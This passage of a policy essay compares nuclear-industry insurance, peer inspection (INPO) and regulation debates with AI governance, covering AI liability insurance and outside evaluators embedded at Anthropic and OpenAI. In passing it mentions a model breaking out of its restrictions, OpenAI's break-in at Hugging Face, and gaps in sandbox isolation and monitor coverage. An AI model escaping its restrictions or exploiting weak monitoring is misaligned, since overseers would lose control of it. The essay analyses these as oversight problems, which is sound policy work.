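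The cap may not make owners less careful. Trout (2024) points out in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that bankruptcy limits liability anyway, because a company can't pay more than it has. If the law sets a cap well above a company's own resources and makes it buy insurance up to that amount, the company may have to pay more than it would under unlimited liability.

Owners also have a great deal to lose in an accident. In 2021 the NRC's chairman, Hanson, approved in *Notation Vote Response Sheet* a draft report to Congress that put the cleanup at Three Mile Island at about $973 million, almost 14 times what the insurers paid. The owner also lost a nearly new reactor. It already had strong financial reasons to prevent the accident, but Bert Dunn's warning about turning off the emergency pumps had stayed at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and never reached the owner. The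 Act placed the public's claims on the owner. Putting all the liability on one company makes claims simpler, but it can leave the company that knows most about the danger with none.

Since 1975 each owner has also had a financial interest in the safety of the other owners' reactors. Trout (2025) observes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this did not lead the owners to police one another until after Three Mile Island. They had only a modest reason to do so, because at most $5 million per reactor was at stake.

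### How INPO inspects a plant

RBMK reactors became safer after Chernobyl mainly because engineers modified them. After Three Mile Island, American companies also fitted new equipment, but they put much of their effort into changing how people ran the plants. They opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta in December 1979. Its first head, Dennis Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*, and INPO took many of its ideas about good operation from the nuclear navy.

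A typical inspection goes roughly like this:

1. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people spends around two weeks at a plant. Some work for INPO, and others are operators and engineers on loan from other companies.
2. They watch control-room shifts, repairs and training, and compare them with the best practice they know from elsewhere. The NRC's rules are only a minimum.
3. The team presents its findings to the company's senior managers, who have to say how they will fix each problem.
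4. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.
5. Once a year, at a closed meeting, INPO's president shows the grades to the chief executives of all the companies.

An executive whose plant gets a bad grade from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has to face a room of people whose own plants might suffer if his or hers had an accident. INPO also collects reports of equipment faults and mistakes and sends the lessons to every plant. Such a service could have warned the operators at Three Mile Island about the earlier incident at Davis-Besse.

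INPO is a private body, but a federal licensing rule means a company can't realistically refuse to join. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the companies it covers, currently sells this insurance, and it accepts only members of INPO. INPO's inspections also affect the premiums NEIL charges.

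The public does not see INPO's grades or inspection reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. INPO argues that staff would be less frank with inspectors if their words might appear in a newspaper. That is plausible, but confidentiality also means that residents near a badly graded plant know less about it than the chief executive of a utility on the other side of the country.

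### The evidence that INPO worked

The best-known account of INPO is Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1996). The title refers to the companies' discovery that one operator's accident could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. Trout, drawing on Rees, calls the resulting self-regulation unusually effective.

A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and roughly one by the early 1990s. This drop matters because each shutdown requires the safety systems to work and gives operators a chance to make a mistake, as happened at Three Mile Island.

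Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so researchers have no similar plants outside it for comparison. In the same years, the NRC tightened its requirements for training and control rooms and stationed its own inspectors at the plants. Many reactors were also new in 1980, and new reactors tend to shut down more often while their staff find the faults. Owners wanted fewer shutdowns in any case, since an idle plant sells no electricity.

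The number of unplanned shutdowns is also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. Japan's reactors had very few in the years before Fukushima. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the corrosion in time.

One case from Rees's book shows both INPO's power and its limits. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then shared its unheeded warnings with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. INPO's criticism had its greatest effect after the regulator had acted. In a later article, Rees and Neil Gunningham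 treated the constant threat of stricter regulation as crucial to keeping the system going.

INPO probably made American plants safer, since its inspectors found real problems and companies fixed them. No one can say how much of the improvement came from INPO and how much from the NRC. The safest reading is that peer inspection can add a good deal to a strong regulator, but the record contains no example of it working without one.

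A shared reputation can also encourage companies to hide things. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued Babcock & Wilcox, damaging information about both companies began to come out in court. According to Trout, other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did.

### Insuring AI

American insurers have been excluding AI from their ordinary policies. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability cover, and Verisk, which sells standard policy wording to many insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurers fear "silent" cover, in which a policy that never mentions AI turns out to cover AI errors. Some insurers and start-ups, including Munich Re and Armilla, now sell separate AI policies, but Trout found that these covered only small and medium losses from faulty products.

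Nuclear exclusions in insurance policies look similar to AI exclusions, but the Price-Anderson Act created other cover for nuclear accidents. No American law does this for AI. If an AI agent damages a hospital's computers, the hospital's own policy may exclude the loss, and the developer may have no insurance for it either.

Trout proposes to fill this gap for the worst accidents. In 2024 he recommended making developers solely liable for catastrophic accidents caused by their AI models, even without proof of carelessness. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance. In a 2025 article he examined when insurance reduces harm overall. Insurance can make customers less careful, which economists call moral hazard, so insurers have to offset this by inspecting customers, setting conditions and paying for safety research.

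He thinks this is most likely to work for rare, severe accidents, because ordinary competition already punishes a company whose product fails every day. It also helps if the rules on liability are clear and strict, and if one specialist insurer covers the whole industry. Competing insurers may cut their prices to win customers, and each has less reason to pay for research that its rivals can use. Trout compares two possible laws:

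| Feature | The law he expects to achieve little | The law he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and users of AI | The few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | A wide range of mostly small harms | Named catastrophic risks |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many | None for major threats, such as weapons of mass destruction or failures of critical infrastructure |
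| Insuring through one's own subsidiary | Allowed | Forbidden |

Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer $2 billion of cover, so Trout wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual like NEIL. He also wants governments to threaten to make insurance companies provide joint cover if the developers refuse. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the article.

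His conversations with insurers suggest that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover would cost 6 to 10 per cent of the insured amount each year. Liability cover of $500 million for a nuclear site costs an average of about $1.5 million a year, or 0.3 per cent, so AI cover would cost at least 20 times as much per dollar of cover. Even so, a $2 billion policy at those rates would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, roughly what Anthropic took in per day in the third quarter of 2026. That would not slow a company that believes it is in a race, so any improvement in safety would have to come mainly from the insurer's inspections and conditions.

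Trout's case for a mutual insurer rests heavily on the nuclear record. He notes that Three Mile Island happened even though American Nuclear Insurers, which belongs to outside insurance companies, covered the plant's liability. NEIL and INPO have a better record, but they were created after the accident, when the NRC and the nuclear companies were making many other changes, so the comparison can't show that ownership of the insurer made the difference.

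Making the developer solely liable also has a drawback. If the company that uses an agent never has to compensate victims, it has less reason to pay people to review the agent's work. Trout responds that users can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and developers know more about them than users do. This may be true when a model breaks out of its restrictions, but the argument applies poorly when the user removed them.

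*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a federal body certify AI developers' safety practices, and cites the Price-Anderson Act as proof that a liability cap can persuade companies to adopt rigorous standards voluntarily. The history doesn't really support this, because reactor owners needed a licence whether or not they wanted the cap. Anderson's bargain of 1957 is a better precedent, because Congress made openness a condition of something the industry wanted.

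No insurer can cover the most extreme risks. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that private insurance suits AI losses with identifiable victims and measurable damage, but that insurers often need government backing to cover catastrophes. She also asks why taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that may not benefit the public as a vaccine does. No policy can compensate anyone for human extinction. Trout accepts this, but expects efforts to prevent insurable catastrophes to also reduce the risk of uninsurable ones.

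### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. The company can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

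OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on subjects it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Unlike INPO's inspectors, these evaluators can publish their findings, but a bad report carries no penalty. A poor grade from INPO raises a company's premiums and may attract the NRC, whereas a developer that ignores METR risks only bad publicity. Comparing these evaluators to bank examiners also overstates their power, because an examiner works for a regulator that a bank can't ask to leave.

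The power to redact matters most when a finding embarrasses the company. A company might reasonably remove a password or an unpatched flaw, but its lawyers could consider the description of a serious weakness in its monitoring equally confidential. Publishing the number and general subject of the redactions would make abuse easier to spot. Evaluators also need employees who will explain what the records mean, and the October dismissals at OpenAI may have made them harder to find.

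METR now works inside two competing developers, so it could notice problems they share. INPO's inspectors routinely notice problems shared by nuclear plants and pass the lessons on. If METR's agreements prevent it from telling one company what it has learned at the other, much of the benefit of working inside both is lost.

### Whether AI companies are hostages of one another

In the October 2026 opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj applies Rees's phrase to AI, writing that the largest AI companies increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another. He asks whether they can act by themselves before they lose credibility and suffer legal consequences. If one company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow. If it releases a dangerous model without enough safeguards, they may take that as permission to do the same.

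This dependence differs from the one Rees described. Nuclear companies had a reason to restrain each other because they feared that another company's accident would damage them, whereas the companies Bhardwaj describes are pushed to copy a reckless rival for fear of being overtaken. AI developers face both pressures, but until an accident happens, competition is the one they feel daily.

David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the drafting of its main safety framework, wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or airlines. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* summarises his essay in The Atlantic. Robinson attributes the summer's incidents to "the speed and flexibility with which people operate" and calls for several layers of safeguards, so that one human error can't lead to disaster. This is sound advice if the layers fail independently,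 but copies of one model checking each other's work might fail together.

AI companies share some of the advantages INPO had. INPO began with several dozen member companies, and the American frontier has only about half a dozen, few enough for their chief executives to meet as a group. They could start with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of them founded in 2023, though Trout thinks it has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO. Keeping every developer in such a body would be difficult. Nobody can run an American power reactor without a licence and insurance, but a developer can train a model without joining anything, and Chinese companies release strong models for anyone to download. If five developers each had a one in ten chance of wrongly judging the same dangerous type of model to be safe, and they judged independently, the chance that at least one would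 release it would be 41 per cent.

AI companies share a reputation, though less completely than nuclear companies do. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records, and within weeks politicians were talking about the whole industry. But a customer who loses confidence in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic the same day, so an accident at one company can also benefit its competitors.

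Competition is a more serious obstacle. In 1979 most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so they lost nothing by showing a visiting engineer how they ran a plant. INPO survived when many states later opened their electricity markets to competition, so a monopoly may matter more for starting such a body than for keeping it going. AI developers would have to start one while competing for the same customers, and a visitor from a rival could learn things worth billions of dollars. Using independent evaluators as inspectors avoids part of this problem. Companies that agreed to delay a release might also break competition law, unless Congress gave them an exemption.

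The AI industry's lack of a regulator is harder to make up for. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, but under the White House accord, only a company's own board must be told what its outside evaluators find. A developer would have more reason to listen to its inspectors if it expected the European Commission to restrict a model's sale.

INPO's teams also knew what a well-run plant looked like, because they had seen dozens of similar reactors and could compare each with the best. Robinson complains that the AI industry hasn't defined alignment, so an inspector can't yet grade a company on it. Some narrower practices are easier to judge. An inspector could check whether test environments are really cut off from the internet, whether monitors cover every evaluation, and how quickly staff can stop a run after an alarm. OpenAI had failings in all three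 areas before July 2026, and a visitor who had seen a better-run laboratory might have noticed them.

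## The argument that nuclear power was regulated too much

Many supporters of nuclear power argue that it was regulated too much. In their view, reactors are one of the safest ways to make electricity, but fear and ever stricter rules made them too expensive, so countries burned more coal. Coal kills people through air pollution even when power stations run normally. If this view is right, the nuclear industry's deadliest institutional failure was too much caution, and copying its regulation for AI could repeat that failure.

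### Deaths per unit of electricity

Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity that 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year:

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
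| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure divides an assumed 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that nuclear plants produced from 1965 to 2021. Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* explains both death tolls. The Chernobyl toll includes 30 early deaths, 19 later deaths among survivors of radiation sickness (most from unrelated causes) and up to 384 deaths from thyroid cancer. At Fukushima, the Japanese government attributed one death to radiation and 2,313 to the stress and disruption of the evacuation. The evacuation therefore accounts for about five in six of the deaths in the nuclear figure, though nobody knows how many people would have died without it.

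Higher estimates of Chernobyl's death toll greatly increase nuclear power's death rate, but it remains below the rates for fossil fuels. Greenpeace's estimate of 93,000 deaths would raise it to about 1 death per terawatt-hour, a third of the rate for gas and a twenty-fifth of the rate for coal. The fossil-fuel rates are probably too low, because they come from a 2007 study of European plants with good pollution controls. Our World in Data suggests that the true global rates could be four to nine times higher.

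An average can still mislead if the worst accident hasn't happened yet. The failure of China's Banqiao dam in 1975 killed about 171,000 people. Without it, hydropower's death rate would be 0.04 instead of 1.3, and dams would look about 30 times safer. A nuclear accident on that scale seems unlikely, since Chernobyl already blew open a reactor that had no Western-style containment building. But an accident at a plant closer to a large city could expose more people. AI has had no comparable accident from which to judge how bad the worst case might be.

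Kharecha and Hansen, in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated how many more people would have died if fossil fuels had replaced nuclear power from 1971 to 2009. They assumed that coal would have supplied about 95 per cent of the missing electricity and gas the rest. They multiplied the electricity from each fuel by its death rate, subtracted 4,900 deaths caused by nuclear power, and arrived at 1.84 million deaths avoided. The death rates could be wrong by a factor of about four in either direction, so the total might be under half a million or over seven million. If gas had replaced all the nuclear power, the estimate would be about a tenth as large.

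Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues criticised the estimate. In *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"*, Kharecha and Hansen denied assuming that nuclear power was the only major option for replacing fossil fuels.

The estimate counts only lives saved by plants that utilities built, so it doesn't measure any deaths regulation caused by preventing other plants. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 80 per cent of the time produces about seven terawatt-hours a year. Generating that electricity from coal instead would kill about 170 people a year at the European death rate. Blaming those deaths on regulation requires showing that lighter rules would have got the reactor built and that it would have replaced coal.

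### How costs changed in different countries

In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published a study of construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those built worldwide. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises the results. They compared "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if each plant had been built in a night. The United States was an outlier, since costs rose much less in many other countries and fell in South Korea. The researchers concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

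Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, gives figures from their data and a newer Chinese study, in 2010 dollars per kilowatt of capacity:

| Country | Earlier plants | Later plants |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 in the 1960s | Nearly $11,000, for plants finished after Three Mile Island |
| Japan | $1,300 to $2,400 through the late 1970s | $2,200 to $5,700 from the 1980s to 2004 |
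| South Korea | About $3,500 in 1972 | $1,762 to $2,061 from 2008 to 2013 |
| China | About $5,180 in 1987 | About $1,300 most recently |

South Korea began with imported reactors, then chose one standard design and had a single company build it repeatedly. American utilities ordered dozens of designs from four manufacturers, so builders learned less from each plant that they could apply to the next.

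Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, rejected the conclusion. They pointed out that South Korea's figures came from its nuclear utility and had not been independently audited, and that almost every other country's costs had risen since the 1970s. They also objected to leaving out interest, which matters more the longer construction takes. If a utility borrows at 10 per cent a year and spends the money evenly, interest adds nearly 30 per cent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and nearly 90 per cent to the cost of one that takes twelve.

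China's falling costs make the more optimistic conclusion easier to believe, but low costs don't prove that a country checks its plants well enough. In South Korea, for example, a 2012 scandal over the certification of parts delayed several reactors.

### Regulation, management and demand in the United States

American nuclear regulation grew quickly in the 1970s. Federal guides to acceptable design and construction increased from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a study by Charles Komanoff quoted in the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Thousands of times at Diablo Canyon in California, workers who found a pipe in the way of another part had to record the conflict, send it to an engineer and wait days or weeks for an approved drawing. A 1980 study cited in the same review attributed a 176 per cent rise in plant costs between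 the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation.

Plants under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979 had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of plants finished earlier. The Institute for Progress reports that the safety changes after the accident added only about 10 per cent to the labour cost of a new plant and 15 per cent to the cost of its materials. This suggests that changing plants during construction was much more expensive than the new requirements themselves. But plants that were already having problems were more likely to be unfinished when the accident happened, so the accident can't explain the whole difference.

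*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) compares the costs of 107 American plants. Engineers usually expect a design to get cheaper as companies repeat it, but costs rose within each of the four most widely built designs, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. The paper also divides the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and compares 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase.

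Pielke links that 72 per cent closely to regulation. In 1988, the government database behind the figure listed new safety rules as a cause, but it also listed low morale and starting construction too soon after the engineering work.

To separate these causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the cost of one component, the containment building, from the amounts and prices of its materials and the wages and speed of its workers. They attributed about 30 per cent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with construction. Another 30 per cent or so came from research and development, including a new design with much thicker steel. Most of the rest came from worsening performance on site. The Institute for Progress applies the first 30 per cent to whole plants, but the building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total. However,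 safety rules may also have influenced the new design and slowed the workers indirectly, so regulation's share could be larger.

Some of the waste came from bad management. A 1980 study found that workers at nuclear sites lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours to crowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 hours to redoing work. Changing rules could contribute to all of these, but a well-run site would still have had enough tools. The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida was also under construction when the rules changed, but it took six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt.

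Poor management also hurt Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the only two reactors that American companies have begun and finished this century. They cost about $35 billion. Pielke cites a Department of Energy report that attributes the problems to incomplete engineering, late deliveries, an inexperienced workforce and parts that failed inspection and had to be redone.

Costs were rising before most of the new rules. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*, the AEC reported an increase of 15 to 20 per cent in the year to March 1968, partly because labour, materials and borrowing had become more expensive. American electricity use had grown by about 7 per cent a year before the 1973 oil crisis, fast enough to double in a decade, but growth then slowed sharply and utilities no longer needed all the plants they had ordered. Hultman and Koomey's *Three Mile Island* (2013) found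 that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident there.

Changing the rules was expensive partly because the AEC had been lenient earlier. It had let utilities start building before it settled important safety questions, so it resolved some of them only after construction was under way. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant near California's San Andreas fault. Requiring plants to withstand earthquakes was reasonable, and it would have been cheaper before construction began. This history is a better argument for keeping rules stable than for having fewer of them.

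### How dangerous is a very small dose?

Radiation rules are based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Most estimates of Chernobyl's eventual toll rely on the same assumption. Critics say that evidence of harm below about 100 millisieverts is weak and that cells can repair some of the damage. Some think small doses may be beneficial. Critics also accuse the committee that endorsed the model in 1956 of ignoring contrary evidence.

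Kharecha and Hansen's figures give the critics some support. They used the linear model to calculate that nuclear power had caused 4,900 deaths, while a United Nations committee had firmly attributed only 43 deaths to Chernobyl's radiation. But small risks don't show up in a count of proven deaths. If each sievert adds about a 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer, as is usually assumed, then exposing 2,000 people to 10 millisieverts each would cause one death, on top of about 400 cancer deaths that would happen anyway. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase with the usual statistical test, researchers would need two otherwise similar groups of around ten million people each.

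Guerra and Khlaaf defend the linear model. They note that the main international radiation bodies have repeatedly reviewed the evidence and kept the model, because the alternatives lack good human data at low doses.

The model also supports a second rule, that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Under this rule, a plant must reduce doses even below the legal limit when the benefit justifies the cost. Suppose a $1 million shield would spare 100 workers one millisievert each per year for 20 years. By the linear model, it would prevent a tenth of a death, at a cost of $10 million per death prevented, which is close to what American agencies commonly consider worthwhile. If doses that small are harmless, the $1 million is wasted.

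Critics blame ALARA for long delays and high costs. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that it already weighs costs against benefits, and that regulators who apply it too cautiously should change how they apply it rather than abandon it. Dropping the linear model would leave most accident precautions in place, because a melted core can deliver doses that nobody considers harmless. It would have more effect on decisions about cleanup and evacuation, and the deaths at Fukushima are a strong reason to make those decisions carefully.

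### The 2025 reform and AI's demand for electricity

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to review all its regulations and to decide on any application for a new reactor within 18 months. He told it to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, and to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy about radiation limits. A companion order set a goal of ten large reactors under construction by 2030 and cited a global race to dominate AI. Under a pilot programme, the Department of Energy can authorise some reactors without an NRC licence. If their builders later apply for a licence, the NRC is to concentrate on new safety issues.

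Guerra and Khlaaf argue that officials are using a supposed AI arms race to discard safety standards that survived the Cold War. They object that the Department of Energy has an interest in speeding up AI, and that the public would bear more radiation risk to benefit AI companies rather than to power its own homes. The department also promotes nuclear power, so its new role partly reverses Congress's 1974 separation of nuclear promotion from regulation.

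An 18-month limit could be more than long enough for the tenth copy of a familiar reactor but far too short for a type that nobody has run. Faster licensing would also do little to meet AI companies' immediate need for power. Guerra and Khlaaf report that the companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, while a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop.

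### The same argument about AI

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, applies the argument about nuclear power to AI in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He attacks the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology's makers should show it is safe before others have to accept it. He says the principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, and calls this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He also writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".

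Delay can cause deaths. Suppose a medical AI model would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and a safety review delays its release by two years. If the review finds nothing, 2,000 people die whom the model would have saved. If the review has a 2 per cent chance of catching a fault that would have killed 100,000 people, it prevents 2,000 deaths on average, as many as the delay causes. For a frontier model, hardly anyone can say what the chance is or how large the harm might be.

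The nuclear argument also depends on a comparison with coal, a widely used alternative with a known, high death rate. AI has no single equivalent, so the effect of a delay depends on the system. Patients may be worse off if a medical model is delayed, while delaying a hacking agent may hurt only its developer. A model's good safety record, like its test results, also may not carry over to its successor.

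*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Andreessen's. It treats the accident as a warning that led the public to demand legislation to reduce future risks, and examines how people might respond to a serious AI accident.

### Whether regulation produced the good record

Guerra and Khlaaf attribute the nuclear industry's safety record to the practices and rules that governments are now weakening. The death figures fit this explanation, since nearly all the deaths came from Chernobyl and Fukushima, where official inquiries found that regulators were weak. But Chernobyl also had a much more dangerous design than Western plants, so regulation isn't the only reason for the safety record. Even if regulation as a whole saved many lives, some of the later rules may have raised costs while adding almost no safety.

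Accidents have also hurt the industry more than their death tolls would suggest. Three Mile Island had no direct health effects, but BBC's *Fragile future for US nuclear power* reports that it helped limit nuclear power across the country. *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later* (Hinderstein, 2026) describes how Italians voted to give up nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and how Germany, Switzerland and Belgium turned against it after Fukushima. Someone who wants more reactors because coal is deadly therefore has a reason to spend more on preventing accidents than the expected deaths alone would justify. Andreessen could answer that exaggerated fear did this damage. He may be right, but nuclear and AI companies still have to plan for how the public actually reacts.

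Critics who consider the regulation excessive would need to name particular rules that cost a lot and prevented little harm. They would also need to show that without those rules, utilities would have built more plants despite weak demand and high interest rates, and that those plants would have replaced coal. St. Lucie 2 and the cancellations before 1979 make this second step difficult. Defenders of strict regulation would need to show that the expensive rules made serious faults rarer. They could compare similar plants before and after each rule, or plants of the same design in countries with different rules. If cheaper plants in South Korea and China had just as few serious faults, and regulators there reported faults honestly, the American rules would be hard to defend.

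For AI, critics of regulation would have to measure the benefits lost to a delay and give a credible upper limit on the harm from releasing a model too early. Supporters would have to show that outside reviewers find dangerous faults that developers miss, often enough to justify the delay. Evaluators could start collecting that evidence now by recording their expectations before each review, then their findings and how long the review delayed the release.

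## What the comparison can and cannot establish

Saarinen lists four features that the nuclear and AI industries share and uses the nuclear record to warn about what could go wrong in AI. This is an argument from analogy. Such arguments range from very good to worthless, and philosophers have a fairly clear idea of what makes one good.

### How an argument from analogy works

Someone who argues from analogy starts with two things that are alike in known ways and concludes that a further property of one may belong to the other too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants, since, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

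The British philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out such arguments in two columns, one for the familiar thing and one for the thing in question. She sorted the rows into three groups, using terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy contains the known similarities, and the negative analogy contains the known differences. The neutral analogy contains properties of the familiar thing that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the other. The conclusion always comes from the neutral analogy, as Reid's conclusion about life on other planets did.

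Hesse thought that the similarities had to be causally connected to the conclusion. Reid had several similarities between Earth and other planets but no reason to think that turning on an axis produces life, so a longer list would not have helped him much. A similarity can even weaken the argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that they might live on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, but it was better suited to life then because it was warmer, and cold makes it harder for life to survive. Similarly, AI companies, like nuclear companies, fear that one firm's accident will hurt them all, but this similarity is a reason to expect fewer accidents.

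Hesse also required that the two things being compared not differ in anything essential to the causal connection. Physicists once learned a lot by comparing heat with a flowing liquid, but Hesse thought the comparison became unacceptable once they discovered that friction creates heat, since pumping water never creates more water.

Her conditions are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal connection between the twelve shared properties and this thirteenth one. But he added, "Let the experiment be made." People who use nuclear history to predict an AI catastrophe can't responsibly test their prediction by experiment, so they need the causal connection more than Franklin did.

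### The four features in Hesse's scheme

We can test whether a feature caused an accident or merely accompanied it by imagining that feature removed and everything else unchanged. The table applies this test to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, and its last column shows the state of each feature in AI.

| Feature | Chernobyl | Three Mile Island | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | A cause: operators did not know that the shutdown system could fail | Little sign of secrecy as a cause | Companies disclose little, and nobody can fully explain a model |
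| Geopolitical acceleration | Mostly an accompaniment: the hurry was about domestic electricity | An accompaniment: the race with the Soviet Union had faded | Prominent in speeches, but companies would hurry anyway |
| Weak early regulation | A cause: the regulator approved a design that broke the safety rules | A partial cause: the NRC had reports of similar events but did not analyse them properly | Some binding rules in Europe and California, few federal ones |
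| Suppressed warnings | A cause: officials hid the Leningrad accident | Managers neglected the warnings but did not suppress them | Clear cases of neglect, disputed cases of suppression |

Chernobyl gives the weakest support to geopolitical acceleration. Without a foreign rival, the Soviet Union would still have wanted electricity for Ukraine, and the RBMK would still have been the reactor whose equipment was easiest to get. Opacity and suppressed warnings also overlap, because the secrecy about Leningrad is evidence for both. Chernobyl therefore supports two causes well, hidden faults and a regulator that was not independent, though Saarinen lists four.

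Hesse's second condition is harder to meet. At Chernobyl, Soviet institutions caused a catastrophe through a reactor whose power could surge when operators shut it down. American institutions also left a known danger uncorrected before Three Mile Island, but the containment building held when the core was ruined. Bad institutions needed a dangerous reactor design to produce a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. We don't yet know whether AI systems are dangerous in a similar way, so this belongs to the neutral analogy. The answer probably depends on the use, since a company can restore a deleted database from a backup but can't recall a stolen model.

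The nuclear record is a better guide to how an AI company might treat a known fault than to how much damage the fault would do.

### Choosing a case because it ended in disaster

Saarinen's critical case is a known catastrophe. Listing a disaster's features doesn't show which of them are also common in industries that had no disaster, and the strength of the argument depends on how common they are there.

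Suppose that one new industry in ten ends in catastrophe, and that 90 per cent of the industries that end this way have all four features. If only 20 per cent of the other industries have them, an industry with all four has a 33 per cent chance of catastrophe. If 80 per cent of the others have them, the chance is 11 per cent, hardly more than the 10 per cent for new industries in general.

The second case looks closer to the truth, because three of the features are very general. Outsiders seldom understand a new technology well. Early regulation is usually weak, since legislators rarely write detailed rules for something that doesn't exist yet. Every large organisation has probably ignored a warning. Geopolitical acceleration is the only feature that many new industries clearly lack, and it has the weakest causal link to the accidents.

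More specific features would make a better test. At Chernobyl, the reactor's designers knew of a fault and did not tell the operators, and the regulator belonged to the ministry that designed the reactor. Many dangerous industries lack these features, and an investigator could check for either one at an AI company.

There are very few cases to test. Four features, each present or absent, give 16 combinations, but by 1986 only about eight countries had ten or more power reactors. Those countries also bought or copied one another's designs, so they are not eight independent cases. Hatz reports that scholars who draw lessons from nuclear history acknowledge similar problems. Zaidi and Dafoe warn about relying on a single case and a possibly biased historical record, and Ord points out that the historical record does not directly show what would have happened otherwise.

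Detailed evidence about one case can partly make up for having few cases. The letters that Soviet institutes wrote after finding the control-rod fault, together with INSAG-7, let historians follow the decisions from one office to the next. They are good evidence of how Chernobyl happened, but they don't show how often similar decisions end harmlessly. Hindsight makes that harder to judge, because a historian who knows about the explosion will notice Soviet secrecy but may never look into secrecy in a country where no reactor exploded.

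### France

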